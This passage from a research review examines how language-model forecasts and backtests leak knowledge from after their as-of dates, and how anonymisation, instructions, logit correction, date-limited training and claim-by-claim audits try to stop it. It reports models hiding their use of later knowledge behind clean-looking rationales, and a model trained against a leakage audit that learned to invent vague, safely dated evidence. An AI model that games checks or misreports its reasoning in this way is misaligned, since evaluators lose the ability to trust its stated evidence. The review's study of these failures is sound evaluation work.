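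DeepSeek's cutoff date is also uncertain. Benhenda gives it as July 2024, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, put it at the turn of 2025. If the later date is correct, the model's training data covered most or all of the supposedly clean period. The returns in 2021 are high enough to justify looking for memorised prices, but they aren't enough to determine how much of the profit came from memory. Benhenda describes the study as a proof of concept that needs more companies and periods.

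*WorldReasoner* (2026) uses a similar argument for forecasting questions that models answered without searching the web. Removing questions that started before the training cutoff lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 10.6 for V4 Pro. The paper presents this as its clearest evidence that memorised knowledge can inflate scores. But the filter also changes the mix of questions and how up to date the models' background knowledge is. Because it uses start dates, it may also remove some questions that resolved after the cutoff, whose answers the models could not have memorised.

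*Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of puzzles written by people, interprets a similar drop more cautiously and does not present it as a measurement of contamination. Some models did worse on recently posted puzzles, including three whose stated cutoffs were late enough to cover them. Lack of exposure can't explain those three drops, so the recent puzzles may be harder. With only 56 recent puzzles, the study couldn't separate contamination from difficulty.

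Li and colleagues use a stronger design to check whether question difficulty could explain the drop, though their main question is whether models can ignore later knowledge when told to. They compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the one they used for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's average Brier score was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21. Each model's score also worsened sharply around its own cutoff instead of on a common date. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to have caused the difference.

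Li and colleagues also found that human forecasters did about equally well on the older and newer questions, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. This suggests the questions were similarly difficult, but it can't rule out outdated knowledge as a cause of a model's score drop. People keep following the news, so their knowledge doesn't become outdated in the way a model's does.

The comparison between the two models has the same limitation. Li and colleagues argue that the questions were equally far from both cutoffs, but the questions came after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had training text from late 2024 that GPT-5.1 lacked, so it could have known more about the background to a question without knowing the answer. The prompt told the models to use nothing from after January 2023, so this background was also forbidden. The result is good evidence of leakage under that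 rule, although the models may have been using later context instead of memorised outcomes. In a backtest with an as-of date in autumn 2024, some of that background would have been allowed.

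## Can later knowledge be hidden, suppressed or left out of training?

Since it is so hard to measure how much leakage has improved a score, many evaluators try to prevent leakage instead. They can hide the names and dates that trigger a memory, tell the model to ignore later events, weaken the memory's influence while the model writes its answer, or use a model that never saw the later text. These remedies remove different things:

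| Remedy | What it removes | What may remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding names and dates | Obvious cues to a memory | Memories that the rest of the text triggers | Information a real forecaster would have had |
| Instructing the model | Open references to later events | Memories that influence the answer without appearing in it | Some forecasts become useless |
| Adjusting the output | Part of a memory's influence | Memories that the adjustment misses | Extra computation, and access to the model's internal scores |
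| Training only on earlier text | The later knowledge itself | Text with the wrong date | A weaker model, and not the one the evaluator wanted to test |

### Hiding names and dates

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried the first remedy on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They asked the model whether a headline was good or bad for a company's share price, then repeated the question with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah". A simulated trader bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. If the model had been using memories of later prices, hiding the names should have lowered the trader's returns. During the training period, it raised them:

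| Headlines | Period | Average daily return, original | Average daily return, names replaced | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web (6,723 companies) | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.251% | 0.310% | 0.066 |
| | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.163% | 0.111% | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters (678 large companies) | January 2015 to September 2021 | 0.107% | 0.138% | 0.017 |
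| | October 2021 to December 2022 | 0.061% | 0.122% | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin reason that remembering the next day's price can only help the model, so its general knowledge of the companies must have hurt more than its memory helped. They call this harm the distraction effect. For example, GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's $160 billion agreement to buy the drug company Allergan as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when the name was removed. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period. The deal collapsed six months later, and the shares fell 15%.

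If GPT-3.5 was using knowledge of the collapse, the distraction was itself temporal leakage, and it made the prediction worse. A backtest can therefore contain leakage even if its score improves when the evaluator hides the names. The argument also depends on the model recalling prices accurately, which it doesn't always do.

Glasserman and Lin attribute part of the difference to overconfidence. On the web headlines, the average loss was 2.42% when only the version with the name led the model to a wrong position, and 0.97% when only the anonymous version did. But the second kind of mistake was about twelve times as common, so overconfidence is not a convincing explanation for those headlines. It fits the Thomson Reuters headlines better, where the mistakes that came with the name were both more costly and more common.

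Removing a company's name doesn't hide its identity if the story is distinctive. A report that an unnamed photography company had won a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients would almost certainly be about Kodak. Engelberg and co-authors developed a stricter procedure, entity neutering, in which one language model repeatedly masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text until another model can no longer recognise the company. William Mullins of UC San Diego presented results from applying it to more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify the company, the original and neutered versions of the article received the same sentiment rating more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

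#### What anonymous text leaves out

Even perfect anonymisation removes useful information. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that lays off 10,000 employees. This is a bad sign at a struggling retailer, but at a profitable technology company it may suggest careful cost control. With the name and number hidden, the two announcements look the same.

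To measure this loss, they had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls from after its training cutoff and estimate each company's risk of a credit rating downgrade within a year. The original transcripts predicted downgrades better than the anonymised ones. Memory can't explain the difference, because the downgrades also came after the cutoff. Restoring the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered much more of the lost information than restoring place names. They estimate that about 41% of the loss arose because the model no longer found the same evidence, and the other 59% because it judged the same passages differently.

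Wu and colleagues found a similar loss with short news headlines, but Glasserman and Lin, who used an older model and hid names differently, did not. Whether names help or distract may therefore depend on the model and the task, so an evaluator should test the effect of hiding names on questions from after the cutoff before anonymising a backtest.

A common way to measure leakage is to compare results with original and neutered text. Mullins describes the difference as an upper bound on lookahead bias. Wu and colleagues object that part of the difference comes from information lost in neutering. That alone would make the bound looser but still valid. The bound fails if names distract the model, because hiding them then improves the forecasts and offsets some of the bias. It also fails if the model still recognises the company, because the results with neutered text then contain leakage too.

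Estimates of how often models recognise masked companies vary widely. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), models matched each of 400 masked sets of company news to one of four similar companies. Commercial models chose correctly 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the news. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which used a different masking method, the best of ten models included the right company among its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model identified both the company and the approximate date in more than 1.5% of cases.

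Those ten models had to name the company without a list of candidates, which is much harder than recognising it among four names. The low figure therefore doesn't rule out partial recall from a masked text. But recognising a company doesn't prove that the model uses what it remembers. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, revealing the names did not improve the predictions of d1-ultra, the model tested this way.

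### Telling the model to ignore later events

Instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date takes fewer resources and leaves the text intact. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues told nine models to use only what was known before 1 January 2023 and tested them on about 470 resolved Metaculus questions. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the rest had resolved after the latest cutoff.

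Without the instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions. Li and colleagues expected a perfectly effective instruction to eliminate this gap in Brier scores, but the actual instruction closed 48% of it. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage that models remember them better.

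#### Clean reasoning, larger gaps

Li and colleagues then prompted the models to write out their reasoning, and used GPT-4o to check it for references to later events. Three of the nine were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o classified 98.8% of their chains of thought as free of such references, compared with 98.2% for the other six models. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 94% of a sample of 36. Yet the remaining gap in Brier scores was larger for the reasoning models, at 0.097, than for the others, at 0.067.

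Nearly all the reasoning looked clean, but a substantial gap remained, which matters more than the small difference in cleanliness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024. Its reasoning included the rarity of such ceasefires and a starting point of 10% to 20%, but its forecast was 4%. A claim-by-claim check would find no later fact in the quoted reasoning. A memory that the war continued could explain the lower number, but so could an ordinary judgement about that war.

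#### The recency objection

The 52% figure doesn't measure how much leakage remained, because even a model that used no knowledge from after January 2023 would probably show a gap. The earlier questions resolved within about 15 months of that date and the later ones at least two years after it, so the model's background knowledge would be much more out of date for the later questions.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 on the same questions from late 2024 avoids this problem. DeepSeek's better Brier score (0.136, against 0.204 for GPT-5.1) may come from later background knowledge rather than memorised outcomes, but a model that followed the instruction would have used neither. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the instruction failed, although it doesn't show how much of the 52% was leakage.

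#### Checking the memory first

A more direct test is to establish that a model remembers something and then see whether it uses it. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, do this for share prices and for the dates of unexpected events. Their benchmark also includes two writing tasks, in which the model lists facts about a topic or notable research papers from before a given date. The table shows how often three models used later information when the prompt only gave the as-of date, and when it also told them not to use anything later:

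| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price one year ahead | 86.6% → 7.2% | 86.6% → 43.9% | 36.2% → 5.9% |
| Date an event one week after the as-of date | 67.3% → 38.0% | 60.3% → 26.7% | 97.4% → 97.7% |
| Date an event one year after the as-of date | 12.1% → 3.5% | 27.9% → 1.9% | 86.1% → 71.7% |
| List facts about a topic | 12.5% → 10.2% | 19.8% → 20.8% | 13.8% → 14.0% |
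| List research papers | 82.0% → 86.1% | 66.2% → 80.5% | 78.4% → 77.3% |

The instruction seems to work best for share prices, where Liu and colleagues count a prediction as leaked if it is within 3% of the actual price. Some predictions made without later knowledge will also be that close. If a forecaster's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30%, about 8% of predictions will fall within 3%. GPT-4o's rate of 7.2% could therefore occur without any leakage.

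However, the instruction also made GPT-4o's predictions much less sensible. Their average difference from human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, for shares that mostly traded at a few hundred dollars or less. A low leakage rate therefore means little unless the forecasts are still reasonable, because a model can avoid giving the remembered price by giving an implausible one.

The questions about dates have a different weakness. They ask exactly when a disaster or election result occurred, even though it hadn't happened by the as-of date, so the only acceptable response is to decline. A model that gives the date has broken the rule, but it may have treated the question as a request for a historical fact. Its answer doesn't show how much the same memory would influence a probability forecast. All three models are also from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

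#### Can models put events in order?

A model must be able to identify which events came after 2016 in order to ignore them. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested this ability by asking models to sort shuffled lists of US presidents. GPT-4.1 sorted lists of two presidents correctly 96% of the time and lists of ten 36% of the time, but it never correctly sorted a list of 30 or more. Its lists were mostly close to the correct order, but it often left out names or added extra ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, and GPT-5 with medium or high reasoning effort, sorted lists of every length perfectly.

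A harder task required the models to pick out the presidents from Ohio or Virginia before sorting them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the right presidents in 2 of 100 trials without extended reasoning and in 98 with it. Better reasoning therefore helps a model identify facts outside a date limit. But Li and colleagues found larger gaps for reasoning models, so chronological errors are unlikely to be the main reason the instruction failed. A later event can influence a model's probability estimate even when the model places the event correctly in time.

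### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to weaken that influence directly. Their method, FinCAD, works with logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For each trading decision, it runs the model on two prompts:

- The context prompt contains the company, the date and the financial data, and asks for a decision to buy, sell or hold.
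- The memory prompt contains the same company, date and task but no data. It begins with an instruction designed to make the model recall what happened.

FinCAD then combines the two scores for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × context score − α × memory score

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the context prompt gives "buy" a lead of 1 over "sell", with 0.4 from the financial data and 0.6 from memory. If "buy" and "sell" are the only options, the probability of "buy" is 73%. If the memory prompt gives "buy" a lead of 1.2 and α is 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 1 − 1.2 = 0.8. The contribution from memory has cancelled out, leaving twice the 0.4 that came from the data.

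If the memory prompt had produced a lead of only 0.6, the adjusted lead would be 1.4, and 0.6 of that would still come from memory. In this simple model, the subtraction removes the memory completely only if the memory prompt triggers stronger recall than the context prompt does. The subtraction also distorts the model's confidence, since a lead of 0.8 gives "buy" a probability of 69%, whereas the data alone would give 60%.

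The choice of memory prompt is therefore crucial. Li, Wang and Ma use an automated search that tries different instructions on up to 200 historical cases from 2005 to 2015 and keeps the one that best helps the model recall whether a share price rose or fell over the following quarter.

FinCAD also varies α by company and date. It has the model complete a sentence about whether the share price rose or fell after the date, and measures the model's confidence. The correction is strong when the model is more confident than usual for that company and its confidence varies from date to date. If the model is equally confident about Nvidia on every date, FinCAD treats this as a general bias about the company and does not correct it. By the same rule, a model that had perfectly memorized the outcome for every date would receive no correction, because its confidence would never vary.

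#### Does it work?

Li, Wang and Ma had five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trade shares of Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon. For Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD lowered the final value of the portfolios for 2010 to 2020 by an average of 45%. The model's Nvidia portfolio, which started with $100,000, ended at $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, the average change was less than 2%.

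FinCAD's effect was much larger within the training period, as intended, but this doesn't prove that it removed foresight. Even without the correction, Qwen earned less on all five shares than an investor who held them throughout. When prices rise this much, a trader who spends less time invested also earns less, whatever the reason for staying out of the market.

The comparison of rankings is more informative. Eleven models traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and Li, Wang and Ma ranked them by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. They then measured how well the ranking for 2010 to 2020 matched the one for 2025, when none of the models could have memorised the prices. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

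| Remedy in the 2010–2020 test | Average rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |
| Names hidden | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction | 0.48 |

This is a rare direct comparison of three remedies. Hiding names and strengthening the instruction both made the match worse. However, the comparison includes only eleven models with one run each, and a single year is a noisy measure of trading skill. FinCAD's advantage also disappeared when Li, Wang and Ma left out Qwen2.5-14B, so the improvement from 0.78 to 0.85 is weak evidence.

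The correction can also damage unrelated abilities. At a fixed strength, it lowered DeepSeek-7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems by 21.3 percentage points, although the other four models' average change across five benchmarks was between −1.7 and +2.2 points. FinCAD needs an extra run of the model for every token generated and access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. Li, Wang and Ma have not tested it on larger models.

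Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, also adjust a large model's logits, but they use two smaller models to do it, one fine-tuned on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep. This avoids the search for a memory prompt but requires collecting the material to forget, which is difficult when the leak consists of general background rather than a list of known outcomes.

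### Training only on earlier text

Leaving later text out of training removes the need to suppress it, provided that the training documents are dated correctly. *DatedGPT*, the family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs, uses the date a web crawler copied each page. A page copied in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it can't describe events from 2016. A page's original publication date is less reliable because the owner may have updated the page since, as happened with the pages that got past search engines' date filters.

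*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) uses FineWeb, the larger collection from which DatedGPT's data come, but describes its dates as publication dates. If they are actually crawl dates, as *DatedGPT* says, the models are less likely to have trained on later text than the paper's description suggests. Older documents have no crawl date to rely on. Wrongly dated text may be how the model with a supposed cutoff of 1930 learned who was president in 1936.

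Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to follow instructions, because the example answers usually come from present-day people or models. To prevent this, *DatedGPT* built its examples from each year's documents, using only words from the source document plus connecting words such as conjunctions and pronouns. Modern models still chose the documents and wrote the questions, so hindsight could affect which topics the examples cover.

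To check the cutoffs, the team measured how well each model predicted the wording of company news from different quarters. The 2020 model's predictions became steadily worse for news published after 2020. This is good evidence that the model wasn't trained on most later text, but the test could miss a few misdated documents because they would hardly affect the average.

A yearly cutoff is also too coarse for questions dated partway through a year. In an earlier version of *DatedGPT*, the 2020 model gave "Joe Biden" a probability of 0.383 as the next words after a phrase about the winner of that year's presidential election. Its training data clearly included text from November 2020, so it would be unsuitable for the Kodak question, which has an as-of date in July. The 2019 model would avoid this problem, but it would lack information about the pandemic, which every investor knew about by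 July 2020. The evaluator would have to supply that background in the prompt without including anything from later in the year.

#### The loss of capability

Date-limited models are also small, because training a separate model for every cutoff is expensive. Each of DatedGPT's twelve has 1.3 billion parameters. Kelly and colleagues scaled up to 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, saving a copy of the model at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They conclude that avoiding lookahead bias costs "very little" performance. Their results for the 2024 copy, PIT-4B, are mixed:

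| Model | Date-limited? | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | PIQA (physical common sense) | ARC-Challenge (school science) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | Yes | 43.9% | 66.5% | 29.5% | 48.9% |
| PIT-4B | Yes | 72.2% | 78.9% | 35.1% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | No | 76.0% | 79.7% | 44.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | No | 76.0% | 80.0% | 54.9% | 69.2% |

PIT-4B almost matches the unrestricted models on physical common sense but is 20 points behind Gemma on school science. Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale rather than the date limit, and the improvement over ChronoGPT supports this. But these comparisons are with other small models, whereas evaluators usually want to test far more capable ones.

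#### Measuring the bias within one family

Date-limited model families are most useful for measuring how much later text changes a result. *DatedGPT* measures this with 61,290 news headlines from 2014 to 2024. In the clean test, the model from the year before each headline rated it as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the biased test, the 2024 model rated every headline. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the clean test and 0.330 points higher in the biased test.

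The team also reports a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, from a regression that includes the clean rating and the difference between the two ratings. The premium is highly significant, but it would be positive even without leakage if the two models made different mistakes, because two imperfect ratings usually predict better than one. Running the same regression with two clean models would show how much of the premium comes from such differences. The increase from 0.283 to 0.330 is easier to interpret, though part of it may reflect legitimate background from the year of the headline, which the previous year's model lacks.

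Kelly and colleagues found no such advantage for later text. They used PIT-4B to turn news articles into numerical summaries, and a statistical method to build monthly portfolios from them for 2014 to 2020. Portfolios from the yearly versions of PIT-4B did about as well as those from the final version, which was trained on text from the whole period. They suggest that training on later text doesn't necessarily make a model's numerical summaries more useful for predicting returns. But when the *DatedGPT* team had PIT-4B rate headlines, the final version did better than the yearly ones, so the size of the bias depends on the task as well as the model.

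#### Why a clean model can't certify another model

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces instruction-following versions of ChronoGPT with training cutoffs starting in 1999. It suggests estimating lookahead bias by comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. But the gap between two unrelated models also includes any difference in skill.

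The *DatedGPT* results show that the estimated bias depends heavily on the reference model. On the headline task, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the rating was 0.295 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.283 for DatedGPT and 0.058 for ChronoGPT. Llama's estimated bias is therefore 0.012 percentage points with DatedGPT as the clean reference and 0.237 with ChronoGPT, about twenty times as much. Both references were designed to exclude later text, but the comparison does not show which of them, if either, performs as Llama would have without later knowledge. A frontier model would differ from these references in skill much more than Llama does.

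A model trained without later data can still provide evidence that a real-world pattern exists. Kelly and colleagues cite a study by Didisheim and co-authors, who found that surprises in news articles predict share returns and confirmed the pattern with date-limited models. Their result shows that the news contained a usable signal at the time. If a larger model finds the same signal, part of its score may still come from memory of later events.

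## Can a written rationale be checked claim by claim for later facts?

Comparing two models can show how later text affects results on average, but an evaluator may also want to know whether one forecast relied on later information. Many forecasting prompts ask the model for a rationale, the evidence and reasoning behind its prediction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) presents an audit that checks whether anyone could have known each claim in the rationale on the as-of date. The audit needs neither the model's training data nor a clean model for comparison.

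### How the audit works

Suppose a model predicts that Kodak's shares will rise on 29 July 2020 and gives two pieces of evidence: Kodak has announced a $765 million government loan, and its share price quadrupled the next day. The audit has three steps:

1. Split the rationale into single factual claims. Here there are two.
2. Find the earliest date on which each claim was public knowledge. The loan was public on 28 July, the as-of date, so the model may use it. The price rise became known on 29 July, so that claim is leaked.
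3. Measure how much each claim contributes to the prediction, by running the model again with different subsets of the claims.

The date in step 2 is when a claim became knowable, which can differ from any date the claim mentions. For example, nobody knew a basketball player's final average for the 2018–19 season until the season ended in April 2019. Between 30% and 50% of claims need no search, because the audit always permits definitions and stable facts and always counts the outcome and its consequences as leaked. For the rest, a language model judges whether the source date the forecaster gave is plausible, and the audit searches the web if it isn't.

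Step 3 uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. A claim's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. With invented numbers for Kodak, the reruns might give:

| Claims the model receives | Forecast probability of a rise |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
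| The loan | 0.50 |
| The price rise | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.95 |

The loan adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.1. The price rise adds 0.55 or 0.45, so its value is 0.5. Write φᵢ for the Shapley value of claim *i*, and let ℓᵢ be 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if it isn't. The Shapley-weighted leakage rate is then

leakage rate = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

The formula uses absolute values because a claim can also lower the forecast. For Kodak, the rate is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 83%, although only half the claims are leaked.

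The number of subsets doubles with each additional claim, so the audit runs all of them for rationales with up to eight claims and a sample for longer ones. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this computation by reporting the unweighted share of leaked claims. Weighting made little difference in an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' study, with 350 cases, where the average weighted and unweighted rates never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. It mattered more in a later test on basketball salaries. When the model had only an instruction to respect the date, its most influential claim was leaked in 70.8% of cases, compared with 48.2% of its five most influential claims.

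### Retrieval made leakage worse

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to 2,769 forecasting questions and three models. They included a control group of questions for which the models could not have memorised the outcomes, and compared four set-ups:

- Instruction only: the prompt gives the as-of date and forbids later information.
- Self-correction: a language model also checks the claims, without searching the web, and the forecaster rewrites its answer if any are leaked.
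- Date-filtered retrieval: the forecaster receives the instruction and search results from before the as-of date.
- TimeSPEC: the forecaster receives the same search results, and a supervisor checks its claims with the help of further searches.

Date-filtered retrieval raised the leakage rate, although it is meant to supply permitted evidence. Even in the control group, the rate was between 16.7% and 18.5%. Memory can't explain this leakage, so the most likely source is pages that got past the search engine's date filter.

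Some of it may also be false alarms. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026), a study of how to train models to respect an as-of date, ran a similar checker on questions from after the models' cutoffs, and the checker flagged at most 0.7% of claims. But those models had no search results, and claims taken from retrieved text may be harder to date.

The first study also includes a smaller test of one model, Qwen3.5-35B, on three tasks. For the share rankings, the model had to order five companies by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, with an as-of date before anyone knew about the pandemic. The table gives the weighted leakage rates:

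| Set-up | Court cases | Basketball salaries | Share rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 11.7% | 58.5% | 26.0% |
| Self-correction | 5.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Date-filtered retrieval | 32.5% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| TimeSPEC | 5.9% | 12.8% | 12.2% |

These percentages depend heavily on the details of the audit. In the *TEMPO* tests, which used the same model on the same kinds of task, only 6.8% of claims in the share rankings were leaked with retrieval, compared with 12.7% without it. Weighting explains little of the gap between 6.8% and 73.3%, because the unweighted leak rate among the five most influential claims in the first study was 72.8%. The two studies used different checkers and gave the model different amounts of retrieved text. An evaluator can compare set-ups within one study, but the same leak rate may not mean the same thing in different studies.

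### Removing leaked claims with TimeSPEC

To prevent leakage, TimeSPEC uses the audit's method of dating claims. The model writes a draft rationale, and the supervisor dates each claim, looking up the doubtful ones on the web. If any claim is leaked, the model writes a second rationale without the flagged evidence, and the supervisor checks that too. The model then makes its final prediction from the approved claims alone.

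In one case, the basketball player Kevin Durant agreed to a four-year contract worth $164.3 million, or about $41.1 million a year, on 30 June 2019. The as-of date was 23 June. Given only an instruction, the model predicted $41.0 million and listed the contract among its evidence, dated vaguely as "late June". Self-correction did not detect this leak, but TimeSPEC's web search did, and the prediction fell to $29.5 million.

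Zhang and colleagues regard the resulting 28% error as the honest result of using only permitted information. But the original rationale also included a permitted claim that the league's rules allowed a player with Durant's experience to earn about $39.9 million. From that claim, a good forecaster could have come much closer without knowing about the contract, so some of the lost accuracy was avoidable.

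On the 2,769 questions, TimeSPEC reduced leakage and lowered accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much more on share rankings in the 350-case version, which used Claude Sonnet 4. There, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.52 with an instruction and 0.17 with TimeSPEC. Since nobody could have foreseen the pandemic, much of the lost accuracy probably came from leakage. TimeSPEC also requires more computation. In the *TEMPO* tests, it could take five or more model calls per case and needed about ten searches, whereas a plain forecast takes one call and no searches.

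Self-correction did about as well as TimeSPEC on all three tasks in the table, so checking the claims may matter more than searching for their dates. However, TimeSPEC started from retrieved text that contained many more leaks. A more serious problem is that its supervisor and the audit use the same prompt to verify dates. If that prompt leads a checker to accept a certain kind of leaked claim, the claim can pass the supervisor and also go uncounted in the leakage rate. Part of TimeSPEC's low rate may therefore come from mistakes that the two checks share. Researchers could estimate how many leaks both checks miss by dating a sample of the approved claims by hand.

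### Can a checker date the claims correctly?

In a worked example from Zhang and colleagues, the dating step both succeeds and fails. The model was asked, as of 1 September 2018, whether regulators would punish Elon Musk for a tweet about buying out Tesla. It cited the settlement but dated it to late August, and the checker corrected the date to 29 September. But the checker also labelled three events from August 2018 as timeless definitions, a category that skips the date check. This did no harm because the events came before the as-of date, but a later event with the same wrong label would have passed unnoticed.

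Even a careful checker often lacks a reliable date for a source. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to date the sources of 5,565 pieces of web evidence from a fact-checking benchmark. They found a trustworthy date on the page for about 40%. For another 40.5%, they had only the date when an archive saved a copy, and for 19.4% they found no date. An archived copy from before the as-of date shows that the page already existed, but a later copy doesn't show when the page first appeared.

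Automated checkers can also disagree. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes a forecasting system with a leak detector, compared two models' judgements of which search results contained later information. One model found 93.8% of the leaks the other found (its recall), but with 29.9% false positives.

When a claim's date is vague, a checker risks either missing leaks or raising false alarms. The audit by Zhang and colleagues uses the last day of the period, so "2020" becomes 31 December 2020. With a cutoff of 28 July 2020, a claim that Kodak was a struggling company in 2020 would count as leaked, although investors already knew it.

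The leakage rate also depends on how a checker splits the text into claims. *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, dates a statement by whichever of its details became public last. If the checker treated the loan and the price rise in the Kodak rationale as one claim, this rule would date the whole claim to 29 July and the leakage rate would be 100%. Splitting them into two claims gives 83%, although the rationale contains the same information.

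### Do the reruns show what drove the forecast?

The Shapley values come from the same model that made the original forecast, and leaving a claim out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the model's memory. The published rerun prompts also omit the as-of date. If the model has memorized Kodak's rise well enough, it might output 0.95 for every subset, including the empty one. Every Shapley value would then be zero and the leakage rate would be undefined, even though memory determined the forecast.

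The Durant case suggests a milder version of this problem. The model's prediction of $41.0 million was exactly a quarter of the $164 million in its leaked claim, so it appears to have divided that figure by four. Yet the claim received only 22% of the weight. The model may have remembered the contract in the reruns that left it out, or the permitted claim about the $39.9 million limit may have led to a similar figure. The reruns can't distinguish these explanations. They measure how the model responds to a supplied list of facts, which may differ from how it reached its original answer.

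The rate is also only a share, so it can be high even when the leak barely moved the forecast. If the two Kodak claims were worth 0.001 and 0.005 instead of 0.1 and 0.5, the rate would still be 83%. In their study of backtest scores, Zhang and Stadie call an average leakage rate "the wrong audit object" because the distortion in a score also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without the leak. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a leakage rate from a model's accuracy to get a corrected score.

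### What if the model leaves the leaked fact out?

The audit can only check claims that the model writes down. The published prompts instruct the model to list its own evidence and omit any fact that might not predate the as-of date. The Kodak model could comply by leaving the price rise off its list and still forecast 0.95, and the leakage rate would fall from 83% to zero. Li and colleagues found that there can be a large gap in scores even when the reasoning contains almost no references to later events.

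The 350-case version contains evidence that this happens. On share rankings, telling Claude Sonnet 4 to respect the as-of date cut the leakage rate in its rationales from 17.1% to 3.4%, but its rankings correlated with the actual ones almost as well as before (0.52, down from 0.54). The model probably still used what it knew about the pandemic without stating it, although the few remaining leaked claims may have been enough for some rankings.

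A rationale with a leakage rate of zero can still be influenced by later knowledge. In one case, the model ranked five healthcare companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna, as of 1 December 2019. With TimeSPEC, its leakage rate was 0%, and it still correctly ranked Moderna first, citing the company's recovery during 2019. This may have been a fair judgement or a lucky guess, but a model with the vaccine in its training data could also have selected permitted facts that favour Moderna. The prompt for rewriting a rationale includes the previous evidence list, so any leaked claims are still in the model's input when it generates replacements.

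A low rate therefore shows only that the checker found little later information in the evidence the model presented. Ding and colleagues add that the test is meaningful only if the model has memorised the relevant later facts, since otherwise it has nothing to leak. A high rate is more informative because it comes with specific claims whose dates a person can verify. It shows that the model broke the rule, even if the weights are unreliable.

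The rate becomes even less informative if developers train a model to lower it. In an early version of *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie rewarded a model for accurate predictions and for having few leaked claims. Within 50 training steps, the model had learned to invent vague evidence with safe-looking dates, and it cited only 53% of its listed evidence in its reasoning, down from 88%. They later added rewards for listing more evidence and citing it, which stopped the decline, but neither reward depends on whether that evidence produced the prediction.

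## Do models say so when a hint gave them the answer?

An audit of written claims can find a leak only if the model writes down the leaked fact. It's hard to measure how often models do this with memorised outcomes, because the evaluator rarely knows which memories affected an answer. Researchers who study chains of thought avoid this problem by planting a hint themselves. They can then ask the question again without the hint and check whether the original reasoning mentioned it.

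### The paired design

The experimenter asks a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. Suppose the model answers A without the hint, but C when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. If the model answers A again or switches to B, the experimenter excludes the pair, because nothing suggests that the model followed the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which the reasoning gives the hint as a reason for the answer.

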